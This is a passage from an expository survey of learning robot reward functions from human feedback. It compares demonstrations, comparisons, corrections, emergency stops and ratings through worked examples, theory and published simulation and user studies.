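Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a learner that receives demonstrations and also chooses comparisons gets at least as much information by taking the demonstrations first. This gives some theoretical support for the order in which Jeon and colleagues' learner asked its questions.

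In the mug example, suppose the owner will give one demonstration and answer one comparison, both at β = 2. If she demonstrates the left route first, the learner can ask her to compare it with another route, and the two answers yield 0.89 bits in total. If the comparison comes first, the learner has to pick two routes blindly. Half the time, neither is the route she later demonstrates, and the total is 0.83 bits. The demonstration contributes the same amount either way, so the gain comes from asking a better comparison.

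The proof works the same way in general, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The person follows the noisy-rationality formula, and the learner knows her β.
- Each answer depends only on what she wants, and not on her earlier answers.
- She would give the same demonstrations whenever the learner asked for them, and the learner has no say in which situations she demonstrates.

The last two could easily fail. Someone who has just compared ten trajectories may have a clearer idea of what she wants, or of what the arm can do, and so demonstrate better. The proof also has a gap when the learner asks for more than one comparison. The best single question after a demonstration is at least as good as any question chosen before it, but a learner that looks only one question ahead isn't guaranteed to find the best series. The result therefore holds for one comparison, or for a learner that plans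 the whole series, but is only likely for the one-step learner that Bıyık and colleagues use.

In their simulations of four tasks with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, taking the demonstration first was consistently better than taking it later, but only slightly. Having a demonstration at all made a much larger difference. In other simulations, a learner with one demonstration and ten comparisons did as well as one with 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a reaching task. One demonstration was worth between 10 and 25 comparisons, far more than the 2.9 in the mug example. But a computer that knew the true reward produced the demonstrations, and the learner chose its comparisons by volume removal, both of which favoured the demonstration.

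In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, the learner did worse with three demonstrations than with one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that several poor demonstrations make the learner confident in the wrong reward, which the comparisons then have to correct. The theorem only covers the order in which to collect demonstrations and comparisons, so it doesn't justify collecting demonstrations that are poor or take too long.

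### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also propose a rule for ending the session. The learner subtracts each question's cost, such as the time it takes to answer, from its expected information gain, and stops if the result is negative for every available question.

Subtracting the time a question takes from the information it provides, instead of dividing by that time, requires someone to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. But it also lets the learner determine when to stop asking. Information per minute only ranks the questions, so a learner using it would keep asking as long as there was anything left to learn.

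Bıyık and colleagues present a proof that this rule is optimal, but the mug example is a counterexample. Suppose only comparisons are available and each costs the equivalent of 0.25 bits. The best first comparison yields 0.24 bits, so under the rule the learner asks nothing. Yet two comparisons yield 0.55 bits and cost 0.50, and three yield 0.89 and cost 0.75. Continuing would have been worthwhile because the first answer makes the next question more informative.

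The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the learner fixes later questions in advance. It relies on questions never becoming more valuable as answers come in, which is true only if the learner can't adapt them. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the same work that information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, the stronger property that would cover a learner that adapts. The rule still did well in their simulations, ending sessions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest, although they had tuned the cost on other simulated users beforehand. It seems like a sensible rule of thumb, but a learner that is about to stop should check whether two or three more questions would together give more information than they cost.

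### A separate β for each kind of feedback

The figures so far assume that the owner is equally reliable at every kind of feedback. If steering the arm is awkward and her β is 1 for demonstrations but still 2 for comparisons, a demonstration yields 0.17 bits and a comparison 0.24, so the demonstration reveals less even if we ignore the time it takes. A little extra clumsiness is enough to remove the demonstration's advantage. The two yield equal information when β for demonstrations is about 1.17, at which point she shows her favourite route 52% of the time instead of 71%.

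Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when β is the same for both. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, this happened when β was low, while demonstrations were more informative when it was high. The result for low β is surprising because a person giving a demonstration could choose either of the trajectories in the comparison, or many others.

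They explain that many of those other trajectories reveal very little. If the mug example had ten more routes that were worth nothing to any owner, such as pointless loops, an owner with β = 2 would demonstrate one of the loops 49% of the time, and the learner would learn nothing from it. A demonstration would then yield 0.34 bits instead of 0.68, still more than the comparison's 0.24. At β = 1, she would pick a loop 64% of the time, and a demonstration would yield 0.06 bits, less than the comparison's 0.08. The learner can leave the loops out of a comparison but not a demonstration. A larger choice set therefore raises the maximum a person could reveal, but it can reduce how much they actually reveal.

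One weakness of comparisons is that the learner may ask about something the person doesn't care about. In a toy model by Ghosal and colleagues, that risk grows with the number of things the person might care about. If there is only one, comparisons reveal more than the other kind of feedback at every β. If there are several, which kind reveals more can depend on β.

Ghosal and colleagues tested their calibration round on simulated people. They fitted β to five answers for each of four known reward functions, then used it to learn an unknown reward from five more answers. When the simulated people were very error-prone, the fitted β worked much better than assuming β = 1, and almost as well as knowing the true value.

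Fitting β also helped with some errors that aren't random. Regret here is 0 if the learner does as well as it would if it knew the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. When the simulated people were both short-sighted and too focused on extreme moments, fitting β cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a learner that knew their exact biases. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic about their chances. No value of β makes the formula match such a person's behavior, and the β that fits best for one reward can be wrong for another.

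They also ran a small study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for five different rewards. The researchers made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting β improved what the learner got from the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback. The theory predicts this, but they had built the difference in difficulty into the task. The study shows that a learner can detect and use such a difference, but it provides little evidence of how large the difference is with ordinary controls.

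### How much rests on an assumed β

Bıyık and colleagues set β for demonstrations by hand. They used 0.02 in most of their simulations and 0.2 in the one that tested the order of questions, which used demonstrations free of human error. Both choices are reasonable for showing that a method works. But lowering β for demonstrations from 2 to 1 can change whether demonstrations or comparisons rank higher, so an assumed value can't establish which is better for real people.

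If β is unknown, it is safer to guess too low than too high. Suppose the owner's true β for demonstrations is 1 and the learner assumes 2. On average, the demonstration then doesn't increase the log probability the learner gives to her true favourite. If the true β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the average gain is still 0.51 of the 0.68 bits available. Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations and advise erring towards a low estimate.

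The advice to guess a low β works for interpreting answers, but it can lead to poor choices about what to ask for. In one of their simulations, β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, and the learner assumed 1 for both. It therefore undervalued the very reliable comparisons and overvalued the nearly random demonstrations. Correcting the values it used to choose questions made a large difference in that simulation. That choice depends on the gap between the two values, which guessing low for both doesn't reveal.

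The two values may not even be on the same scale. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a single choice among whole trajectories, while Ghosal and colleagues treat it as a series of choices, one for each step. Setting β = 1 for each step is not the same as setting β = 1 for the whole trajectory, so "equally rational" means different things in the two models.

Measuring β takes effort as well. Ghosal and colleagues calibrated it with 20 answers of each kind, then learned the reward from five. People may also answer more or less carefully for an assigned goal than for their own. For a household robot that will learn many tasks from one owner, 20 answers may be worth collecting. For a single task, it would make more sense to use a value measured on other people with the same controls, lowered a little to be safe.

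## Theory: what a few answers and unlimited answers can settle

Information gain measures one answer at a time and allows for mistakes. Another branch of theory covers whole sets of answers and assumes that people never make mistakes. The reward functions that remain possible after a set of answers form the *feasible reward region*, and a smaller region means the feedback has settled more.

### A drawing with two features

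Suppose the mug's owner cares about only two things. She loses a points for every second the mug spends above the laptop and b points for every decimetre it travels. Each possible reward function is then a point on a flat drawing, with a on one axis and b on the other. Since doubling both numbers makes no difference to the robot's behaviour, only the direction from the centre matters. At the start, all 360 degrees are possible. (A negative a would mean that she likes having coffee above her keyboard.)

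| Route | Seconds above laptop | Length in decimetres | Reward | If a = 4 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the laptop | 0 | 10 | −10b | −10 |
| Cutting the corner | 1 | 8 | −a − 8b | −12 |
| Wide detour | 0 | 15 | −15b | −15 |
| Straight over | 4 | 6 | −4a − 6b | −22 |

If she says going around is better than going straight over, a must be at least as large as b. On the drawing, a = b is a straight line through the centre, and her answer rules out everything on one side of it. Every comparison rules out one side of such a line, so the first one always leaves 180 degrees.

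A demonstration gives several constraints at once. By taking the mug around, she shows that this route is at least as good as each of the other three, so a ≥ b, a ≥ 2b and b ≥ 0. Together these leave a 27-degree wedge of possible values for a and b.

Two well-chosen comparisons would have left the same wedge, because a ≥ b follows from the other two conditions. Comparisons can also narrow it further. If her true weights are a = 4 and b = 1, and the learner asks her to rank the three worse routes, her answers add a ≤ 7b and a ≥ 2.25b, which narrow the wedge to 16 degrees. More demonstrations on the same desk can't narrow it, because someone who never errs will take the mug around every time.

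Tasks with more features need more comparisons. Hwang and colleagues use five features for the mug task, so fewer than five comparisons always leave some combination of weights completely unconstrained.

### Five answers of each kind

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured these regions in a small grid world where the reward depends on whether the cells along a path are white or grey. They compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, in which a person halts a run partway. For each kind of feedback, they generated random answers from a known reward and calculated what share of the drawing remained possible.

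With five answers of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single demonstration left a thin wedge, because the learner compares the best move in every cell along the path with the other moves there. Further demonstrations changed little. Comparisons kept narrowing the region and nearly matched demonstrations after 15 to 20 answers, while corrections and stops levelled off much earlier.

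Larian and colleagues say that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the number of answers grows. They infer this from what happens with unlimited answers, but in their measurements demonstrations stayed ahead at every number of answers they tried, up to 20.

Comparisons also revealed less because the questions were chosen at random. If the lines fall at random angles, n comparisons leave a wedge of 360/(n + 1) degrees on average, which is 60 degrees after five answers and 17 after 20. A learner that could always choose a question that cuts the remaining wedge in half would narrow it to 11 degrees after five answers.

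### Why the order changes with unlimited answers

With unlimited answers, comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. The other three amount to restricted comparisons. A demonstration shows that the best run from some starting point beats the others from there, but doesn't rank the others. A correction can rank two bad runs, but only if they start in the same place. An emergency stop ranks a run against a halted version of itself. A comparison can rank any two runs, so the other kinds add no information once someone has made every possible comparison.

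This reasoning shows that comparisons do at least as well as each alternative. To prove that they do strictly better, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one comparison gives the learner information that the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail. If the arm always starts from the same spot, corrections as they define them can rank every pair of runs that comparisons can, so the two do equally well.

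Their proofs don't rank the other three kinds of feedback against each other. A correction ranks two runs with the same start, and demonstrations and stops are special cases of this, so corrections must do at least as well as either. But the claim that demonstrations beat stops rests on a drawing for one small grid.

Approximating unlimited answers also takes a very large number of them in practice. *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, an earlier workshop paper by Larian, Belsare and colleagues, used 3,000,000 comparisons for a grid of six cells. Answering them at ten seconds each would take a person more than 8,000 hours.

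### What an emergency stop leaves out

Larian and colleagues explain the weakness of emergency stops by modelling a halted robot as staying where it stopped for the rest of the run. The halted run and the original are identical up to that point. After it, the halted robot keeps collecting the features of one place, while the original robot collects those of the places further along. The two runs therefore differ only in features found somewhere on the original run.

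If the arm never passes near the owner's face, stopping it doesn't reveal how she feels about having hot coffee there. Comparing that run with one in which the arm passes near her face could reveal this.

This argument applies to only one run at a time, and stops on several runs can together cover all the features. In the two-colour grid, a single run that crosses both colours already involves both features, so the argument can't fully explain why stops come last there. The regions also use only the moments when the person stopped the robot. A learner could get more from this kind of feedback by also using the moments when the person could have stopped the robot and chose not to.

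Slow reactions also lead to wrong inferences under this model. If the owner presses the button half a second late, when the mug is already above the laptop, the learner infers that she would rather have the mug hover there than finish the run.

### When a smaller region changes behaviour

On the original desk, every reward function in the 27-degree wedge favours the route around the laptop, so ranking the worse routes wouldn't change what the robot does. But if a lamp blocks that route, only the corner and the wide detour are left. Cutting the corner is then better if a is less than 7b, which is true for some reward functions in the wedge but not others.

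Skalse and colleagues would call this ambiguity a problem, but their test doesn't measure how serious it is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose calculating each choice's largest possible loss under the reward functions still in the region, then making the choice for which that loss is smallest. With a and b scaled so that a² + b² = 1, cutting the corner could lose up to 1 point and the detour up to 2.2, so the robot should cut the corner. After the extra comparisons, cutting the corner is right under every remaining reward function, so its largest possible loss is zero.

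Feedback that reveals more about the reward can still be less useful for learning how to act. In the workshop simulations, Larian and colleagues found that comparisons reduced the learner's uncertainty about the reward more than corrections did, but corrections led to good behaviour sooner. They attribute this partly to the task, since corrections are especially useful when the robot has to reach a goal. After about four demonstrations, the learner's likely regret was close to zero even though there was still uncertainty about the reward.

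This is a reason to stop asking when the robot's behaviour is good enough, even if the reward is still uncertain. Larian and colleagues tested both stopping rules, giving a score of 1 to a rule that always stops at the right time. For demonstrations, a rule based on regret scored 0.89 and one based on uncertainty scored 0.17. For the other kinds of feedback, no rule they tried scored above 0.20.

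### What no amount of data can distinguish

Skalse and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features and allow almost any reward function. For each kind of feedback, they work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with infinite data.

| Unlimited feedback | Reward functions it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations without errors | Those with the same best actions in every situation she visits |
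| Demonstrations with Boltzmann errors | Those that differ by refunded bonuses, or in how they divide an average reward among chance outcomes |
| Comparisons of complete runs without errors | Those that put every run in the same order, such as rescaled versions |
| Comparisons of complete runs with Boltzmann errors and a known β | Those that differ by refunded bonuses |

None of these settles the reward in situations that the robot could never reach.

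The robot receives a refunded bonus when it enters an area and loses it when it leaves. Such bonuses never change which behaviour is best in any environment, so it doesn't matter that the learner can't detect them.

When outcomes depend on chance, a demonstration may not show how much a person cares about each one. Suppose moving fast spills the coffee one time in ten, and the owner demonstrates moving fast anyway. She may love speed and hate spills, or care only a little about either. The robot needs to know which if it has to carry a fuller mug that spills half the time when moved fast. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds differ between two environments, a reward learned from demonstrations in the first may imply almost anything in the second. Comparisons avoid this particular problem because the owner can compare a run that ended in a spill with one that didn't.

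With unlimited data, people who make Boltzmann errors reveal more than people who make none. If someone with β = 1 chooses one run over another 73% of the time, the learner can infer that the difference is one point. If she chooses it 95% of the time, the difference is three points. Someone who never errs would choose the better run every time in both cases, so the learner could infer only which run she prefers.

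Knowing the owner's order of preference is enough when the robot can be sure of each outcome, but often not when it has to take risks. Suppose the arm could squeeze between the laptop and the lamp, but would sometimes hit the laptop. The owner would rather it squeezed through cleanly than went around, and would rather it went around than hit the laptop. From this order alone, the robot can't work out how small the risk of hitting the laptop must be for squeezing through to be worthwhile. Most of the other sources that Skalse and colleagues studied are enough to find the best behaviour, as long as the environment stays the same.

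Errors also make an unlimited supply of demonstrations more informative. Someone who sometimes takes bad routes will take the less bad ones more often, so the learner can eventually rank them. But if she cuts the corner 6% of the time and takes the wide detour 3% of the time, the learner needs about 400 demonstrations to distinguish that difference from chance. Smaller numbers of imperfect demonstrations can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding them shrank the feasible region.

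### Teaching in a second environment

Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that a second environment removes. If every possible run in the first environment has the same amount of some feature, no answer there can depend on that feature's weight. For example, if the owner's chair is placed so that every route spends two seconds near her face, she could answer any number of questions without revealing how much she minds. If the chair were moved so that some routes spent less time near her face, her choices between routes could reveal it.

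They also calculated the region left by all the best demonstrations in each of 200 random layouts of a six-cell grid. Some layouts left a thin wedge and others a much larger one. In another example with two layouts, a reward learned in the first would carry over to the second, but not the other way round. These examples use only demonstrations, so comparisons in the same layout might have removed some of the ambiguity.

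Demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to learn a transferable reward, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Its method collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then collects more where they should be most informative. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so changing the environment may often help more than changing the kind of feedback.

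Brown and Niekum had already developed a way to choose demonstrations for a single environment in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their program lists the lines that bound the feasible region and discards the redundant ones. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most missing lines.

Larian and colleagues extend this approach to several environments and kinds of feedback in an algorithm called HSCOT. It first picks the environment that can supply the most missing lines, and keeps adding environments until together they can supply every line. It then picks individual answers within those environments in the same way.

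They tested HSCOT on two kinds of grid world, each with 50 layouts, ten of which they held back for testing. On those ten, the learned behaviour was perfect in the first world and nearly perfect in the second. Picking the same number of answers at random gave worse results throughout. HSCOT needed the fewest layouts with demonstrations, averaging 4.3 in the first world and 5.5 in the second. With emergency stops, it needed 12 in the second.

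Random selection also produced a ranking that differed from the theoretical one. In the second world, which contained lava, the learner learned more from random emergency stops than from random comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, which mattered most to the reward, while two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in whether they touched it.

### How much the assumptions matter

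HSCOT requires the true reward, which people can rarely write down, and every line that the training layouts could supply. It therefore shows how few answers could be enough if they were chosen ideally, and a person would probably need to give far more. It also counts every answer equally, however much effort the answer takes.

The feasible region can contain the owner's true reward only if the learner measures the features she cares about. If she also minds the motor's noise and the learner doesn't measure noise, no point on the drawing represents her true reward. Further answers may then narrow the region around a wrong reward, or contradict each other until no reward fits them all.

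Mistakes are a more common problem. One wrong answer can remove the true reward from the region, and no later answer will bring it back. If each comparison has a 95% chance of being right, a set of 20 contains at least one mistake more than 60% of the time. A mistake in a demonstration can do more damage, because it adds several wrong constraints at once. If the owner cuts the corner by accident, the learner is left with a 30-degree wedge that excludes her true weights.

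The noisy-rationality model avoids this by making reward functions less likely instead of ruling them out. For demonstrations, Lazzati and Metelli also describe keeping every reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is within some margin of optimal. A wide enough margin keeps the true reward in the region, but it also makes the region larger, so demonstrations lose some of their advantage.

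### With an hour to spend

The results for small numbers of answers are a better guide to how someone should spend the first part of an hour than the order for unlimited answers, which helps little. In the grid that Larian and colleagues used, one demonstration narrowed the region about as much as 15 to 20 random comparisons. People took 19 seconds for each comparison of vibration patterns, and at that pace 15 to 20 comparisons would take five or six minutes. A demonstration would be the better start if it took less time than that, including set-up. The estimate of 15 to 20 comparisons fits the 10 to 25 per demonstration in the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, but both figures come from demonstrations without human errors.

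The unlimited case is more useful for deciding when to switch. After one perfect demonstration on the owner's desk, more perfect demonstrations from the same starting point would reveal nothing new. If the robot may one day find the best route blocked, she should spend the next few minutes ranking the worse routes. If it will also work on other desks, she should move the laptop and demonstrate again. If it will only ever carry coffee across this desk, and the route around the laptop will always be clear, she can stop after the first demonstration.

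## Simulations in which the learner chooses what to ask

Theory suggests asking for a demonstration first and comparisons later. Simulations test this over a whole session, with a program standing in for the person. The program answers according to a reward function known to the researcher but hidden from the learner, so the researcher can check the learner's estimate after every answer. The researcher can also easily rerun the session with another kind of feedback or collect 10,000 answers.

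### How INQUIRE picks a question

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, built a learner of the same name that chooses both the question and the kind of feedback. It can ask for a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a yes/no verdict. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner holds a sample of possible reward functions, which are random at the start. It generates random trajectories from the robot's current position and calculates what each would be worth under each reward function.
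2. For each kind of feedback, it scores every question it could ask about those trajectories by expected information gain.
3. It takes the best question of each kind and asks whichever scores highest.
4. It adjusts every reward function in the sample to make all the answers so far as probable as it can. The average of the sample is its current estimate.

All four kinds of feedback use the table of rewards from step 1, which keeps the calculation manageable. A demonstration counts as choosing one trajectory over every other in the table. A correction counts as a comparison between the teacher's version and the robot's. A "yes" favours the trajectory shown over the rest, and a "no" favours the rest.

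If the learner adjusted every reward function as far as possible in step 4, the functions could end up nearly the same, and the learner would seem to have nothing left to ask. The researchers therefore stop the adjustment early to keep the sample spread out. Where they stop partly determines how uncertain the learner appears to be, and so what it asks next.

### One demonstration, then comparisons

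Fitzgerald and colleagues tried INQUIRE on four tasks, with ten runs of 20 questions each. In three of them (steering a simple simulated robot, landing a spacecraft and placing toppings on a pizza) it asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though it sometimes returned to demonstrations in the landing task.

In the fourth task, the learner had to estimate eight hidden numbers directly. A demonstration would have given it the answer, so the researchers disabled demonstrations. INQUIRE asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and comparisons after that. The researchers say it switched because comparisons became more informative only once the estimate was fairly good.

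Another possible cause of the early preference for corrections is that their probabilities in the published formula don't have to add up to one. The formula gives each possible correction the probability that it would beat the robot's trajectory. If the robot shows a middling trajectory out of 1,000, about 500 others are better, so the probabilities add up to roughly 500. Unless the program rescales them, the score for corrections isn't comparable with the scores for other kinds of feedback.

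The switch away from demonstrations is easier to explain. In one version of the tasks, the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same starting state. As on the mug owner's desk, a teacher who never errs will then repeat nearly the same demonstration, but the robot can still ask the teacher to compare two trajectories whose ranking it doesn't know.

This explanation assumes that the teacher is reliable. INQUIRE sets β = 20 for every kind of feedback, a value the researchers chose by trial. In the example with four routes past the laptop, a person with β = 20 would practically never demonstrate the wrong one. At β = 2, a second demonstration from the same start would yield 0.41 bits, because it would help to show whether the first was a slip. The best comparison would yield only 0.22 bits. A learner designed to allow for ordinary human slips might therefore ask for a second demonstration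 before moving on. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest giving each kind of feedback its own β.

Averaged over the tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards than learners restricted to one kind of feedback. It also beat DemPref, an earlier method that always takes three demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. The researchers credit INQUIRE's ability to adapt, but DemPref also picks its comparisons by volume removal, which can favour useless questions. And in three of the four tasks, INQUIRE followed a nearly fixed schedule. The experiment didn't include a learner that always took one demonstration and then picked comparisons by information gain, which might have done just as well.

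### Dividing by the logarithm of cost

INQUIRE can also take effort into account. Fitzgerald and colleagues assign an effort value of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes/no verdict. These values are examples, have no unit and aren't based on measurements. The learner divides each question's information gain by the logarithm of its effort value.

The logarithm shrinks the relative difference in cost between questions. A demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict, but log 20 is only about 1.9 times log 5. If a demonstration would reveal three times as much as a verdict, INQUIRE will request the demonstration, even though the verdict gives more information per unit of cost.

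The size of the penalty also depends on the unit used to measure the work. Changing the unit leaves the work the same but may change which questions the learner asks.

| Cost of a demonstration and a verdict | Relative penalty, dividing by cost | Relative penalty, dividing by log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 and 300 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 20 and 5 (as published) | 4 | 1.9 |
| 5 and 1.25 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 | Undefined, because log 1 is zero |

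Costs below one cause a worse problem. If the published costs were in seconds and someone entered them as fractions of a minute, all four logarithms would be negative, and the learner would favour the kinds of feedback that reveal least. Dividing by the cost itself, rather than its logarithm, avoids these problems.

With the published costs, INQUIRE asked for more verdicts. It asked for them at the start of the steering task, in the middle of the number-estimation task, and throughout the landing task. On average, it also got closer to the true reward than the other methods did for the same total cost. The researchers calculated that total by adding up the plain costs, but INQUIRE used a different measure to choose what to ask. Had it divided by plain cost, it would have favoured verdicts more strongly and might have scored better still.

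### Does the order hold elsewhere?

In a grid-world experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the learner also moved from demonstrations to comparisons, which gives some independent support. They used four grids for the questions and four more to test what the learner had learned, and averaged the results over 50 hidden reward functions. Over ten rounds, demonstrations alone narrowed the possible rewards quickly and then levelled off, while comparisons alone narrowed them more slowly but further.

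A likely reason that demonstrations levelled off here is that a demonstration shows which run is best without ranking the others. Larian and colleagues give the same explanation for the case of unlimited answers. Repeating the same starting state can't explain the levelling off, because the learner could pick from ten pairs of start and goal in each grid.

In later simulations, one of INQUIRE's developers varied the form of reward function that the learner assumed (Callaghan, 2023, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*). In a new version of the pizza task, a learner that estimated only how much each feature mattered asked mostly for demonstrations throughout. A learner that also estimated the ideal value of each feature, such as how much of the pizza to cover, typically began with demonstrations and then switched to comparisons. Even for the same task,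 the best kind of question therefore depends on what the learner is trying to estimate.

Mixing kinds of feedback didn't clearly help either. Callaghan scored each learner by how closely its pizza resembled the teacher's ideal. When learner and teacher used the same form of reward, learners scored at least 0.998 after 20 questions with demonstrations alone, 0.67 to 0.84 with comparisons alone, and 0.93 to 0.999 when they chose among all four kinds. But a demonstration in this task is the teacher's ideal pizza, so a learner that receives one has seen the answer it is scored against. Callaghan also cautions against designing demonstration-only systems on this basis, since the simulation leaves out effort and frustration.

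In the landing task, the learner asked for demonstrations almost every time, unless Callaghan restricted it to a stored set of trajectories. He needed that restriction for a study with 11 people, because generating new trajectories took minutes per question. That wait doesn't affect simulated teachers, but it would have to be counted in a real person's time. The learner's choices of feedback in the study roughly matched simulations with the same restriction, but it performed worse than in the original simulations. Callaghan found a similar drop when he reran the simulations with stored trajectories, so human error may not have been the cause.

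### Six kinds of feedback, 10,000 examples each

The experiments described so far involve a handful of features and at most 20 questions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* covers much larger problems, in which a neural network learns the reward and a second program then learns to act on it. Its ten environments include simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, a robot arm that sweeps an object, and three driving tasks. The learner receives a fixed set of 10,000 examples of one kind of feedback instead of choosing its questions. Most of the examples are about stretches of behaviour up to 50 steps long.

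The results depend heavily on how the researchers generated each kind of feedback from the true reward:

| Simulated feedback | How the program produces it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Sorts total rewards into ten equal bands and gives a score from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Picks the stretch with more reward, leaving out pairs that are nearly equal |
| Demonstration | Records the best run by already trained programs |
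| Correction | Replaces a stretch with an expert's version from the same start, if that earns more |
| Description | Groups similar moments and gives each group's average reward |
| Comparison of descriptions | Says which of two groups has the higher average reward |

With error-free feedback, every kind worked in at least some environments, and some kinds matched the expert programs in three environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Ordinary comparisons had no general advantage, which the researchers see as a challenge to the dominance of comparisons in current practice.

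That conclusion seems fair for the simulated feedback, but the success of descriptions there is little evidence of how well they would work with people. Each description is a number giving the average true reward for a particular group of positions and movements, not a sentence such as "stay away from the laptop". A person who could supply 10,000 such numbers would have little need for reward learning. The researchers acknowledge that real descriptions would be difficult to collect.

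They then added errors of roughly similar size to each kind of feedback. Descriptions held up best. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward, while those learned from demonstrations had a lower correlation to begin with and changed less. Moderate errors sometimes improved the behaviour learned from corrections, perhaps because they stopped the learner from giving tiny differences too much weight.

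Assuming equal errors is a reasonable way to test the learning methods, but people's errors probably differ between kinds of feedback, just as β can. The researchers recommend fitting the errors to measurements from human experiments. Until someone does, the ranking under noise can't show which kind of feedback is most reliable in practice.

A learned reward that resembled the true one also didn't guarantee good behaviour. In one task with a simulated four-legged body, the learned and true rewards correlated strongly, but the trained program performed poorly. With a simulated human body, the correlation was lower, yet the program came close to expert performance, particularly when it learned from demonstrations. INQUIRE's main measure, the distance between the estimated and true weights, could therefore be misleading in larger tasks, though Fitzgerald and colleagues also tested behaviour.

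Averaging the rewards learned from all six kinds of feedback worked as well as using the best single kind for a simulated running body, but no better than the average single kind for a walking one.

### Equal numbers and equal effort

Most of these experiments count every answer equally, whatever its kind. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead gave their learner unequal numbers of each kind. In three small grid worlds, it received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 emergency stops. They scored the resulting behaviour on a scale where random actions score 0 and a program trained on the true reward scores 100.

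No one kind of feedback scored highest in every grid. In a grid where rewards were rare, the single demonstration scored 95 and the 64 comparisons scored 80. In a grid with a trap, the comparisons scored 78 and the demonstration scored 47. In a grid with a cliff, the 256 stops scored highest, at 84. Combining all four kinds scored at least 95 in every grid.

Part of that advantage came from having more answers. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of answers fixed, using a single informative kind of feedback often worked better in the grid worlds than mixing several kinds. In three larger control tasks, combinations did at least as well as the best single kind.

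In the cliff and rare-reward grids, the combination also kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were less reliable than the learner assumed. It kept only 38% to 50% when the demonstration was unreliable, even though the learner received just one demonstration alongside 384 other answers. The learner treated that demonstration as strong evidence, so a mistake in it lowered performance more than many mistakes in the other answers.

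Fixing the total number of answers still doesn't equalise the effort of giving them. The simulations leave that effort out, but times measured with real people give a sense of it. At the 19 seconds people took to compare vibration patterns, 64 comparisons would take 20 minutes and 10,000 would take 53 hours. For the participants with paralysis in the study by Shankar and colleagues, 64 comparisons would take about 47 minutes, well past that study's 30-minute fatigue limit.

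## Timed experiments on ratings and comparisons

With real people, researchers have to measure both the errors and the time each answer takes. According to one argument, they don't need to, because ratings must be more informative than comparisons. If the mug's owner scores one route 7 and another 4, the learner can work out which she prefers, but it can't work out the scores from her preference alone. Anyone who wants comparisons could therefore collect ratings and convert them. This argument seems to follow from the *data processing inequality*, the theorem in information theory that processing data can't add information about what produced it.

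The theorem is correct, but the argument also assumes that people compare two things by scoring each in their heads and picking the one with the higher score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

### Seven tasks

The researchers randomly assigned the 100 workers in each of the seven tasks to one of two versions. In one version, workers gave a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photo. In the other, they saw the same items in pairs and judged which had the higher number.

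To put the two versions on the same scale, the researchers turned consecutive ratings into comparisons and counted how many were wrong, with a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so for those two tasks the researchers counted how often workers disagreed with each other. The times are medians for the whole task. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) later published revised figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, which appear in brackets where they differ.

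| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Seconds, comparing | Seconds, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% (17%) | 98 | 181 |
| Ages from photos | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% (20%) | 84 | 305 (144) |
| Misspelled words in a paragraph | 40% | 46% (42%) | 144 (316) | 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% (29%) | 66 | 134 |
| Quality of taglines | 29% (44%) | 31% (42%) | 251 | 342 |
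| Relevance of search results | 22% (31%) | 27% (35%) | 105 | 185 |

In the 2014 figures, direct comparisons had fewer errors than converted ratings in every task. If people compared by scoring both items first, the two error rates should have been about the same. Shah and colleagues conclude that people judge differently when they compare than when they rate. This seems natural for circles, since someone can see that one circle is bigger than another without knowing what fraction of its box either fills.

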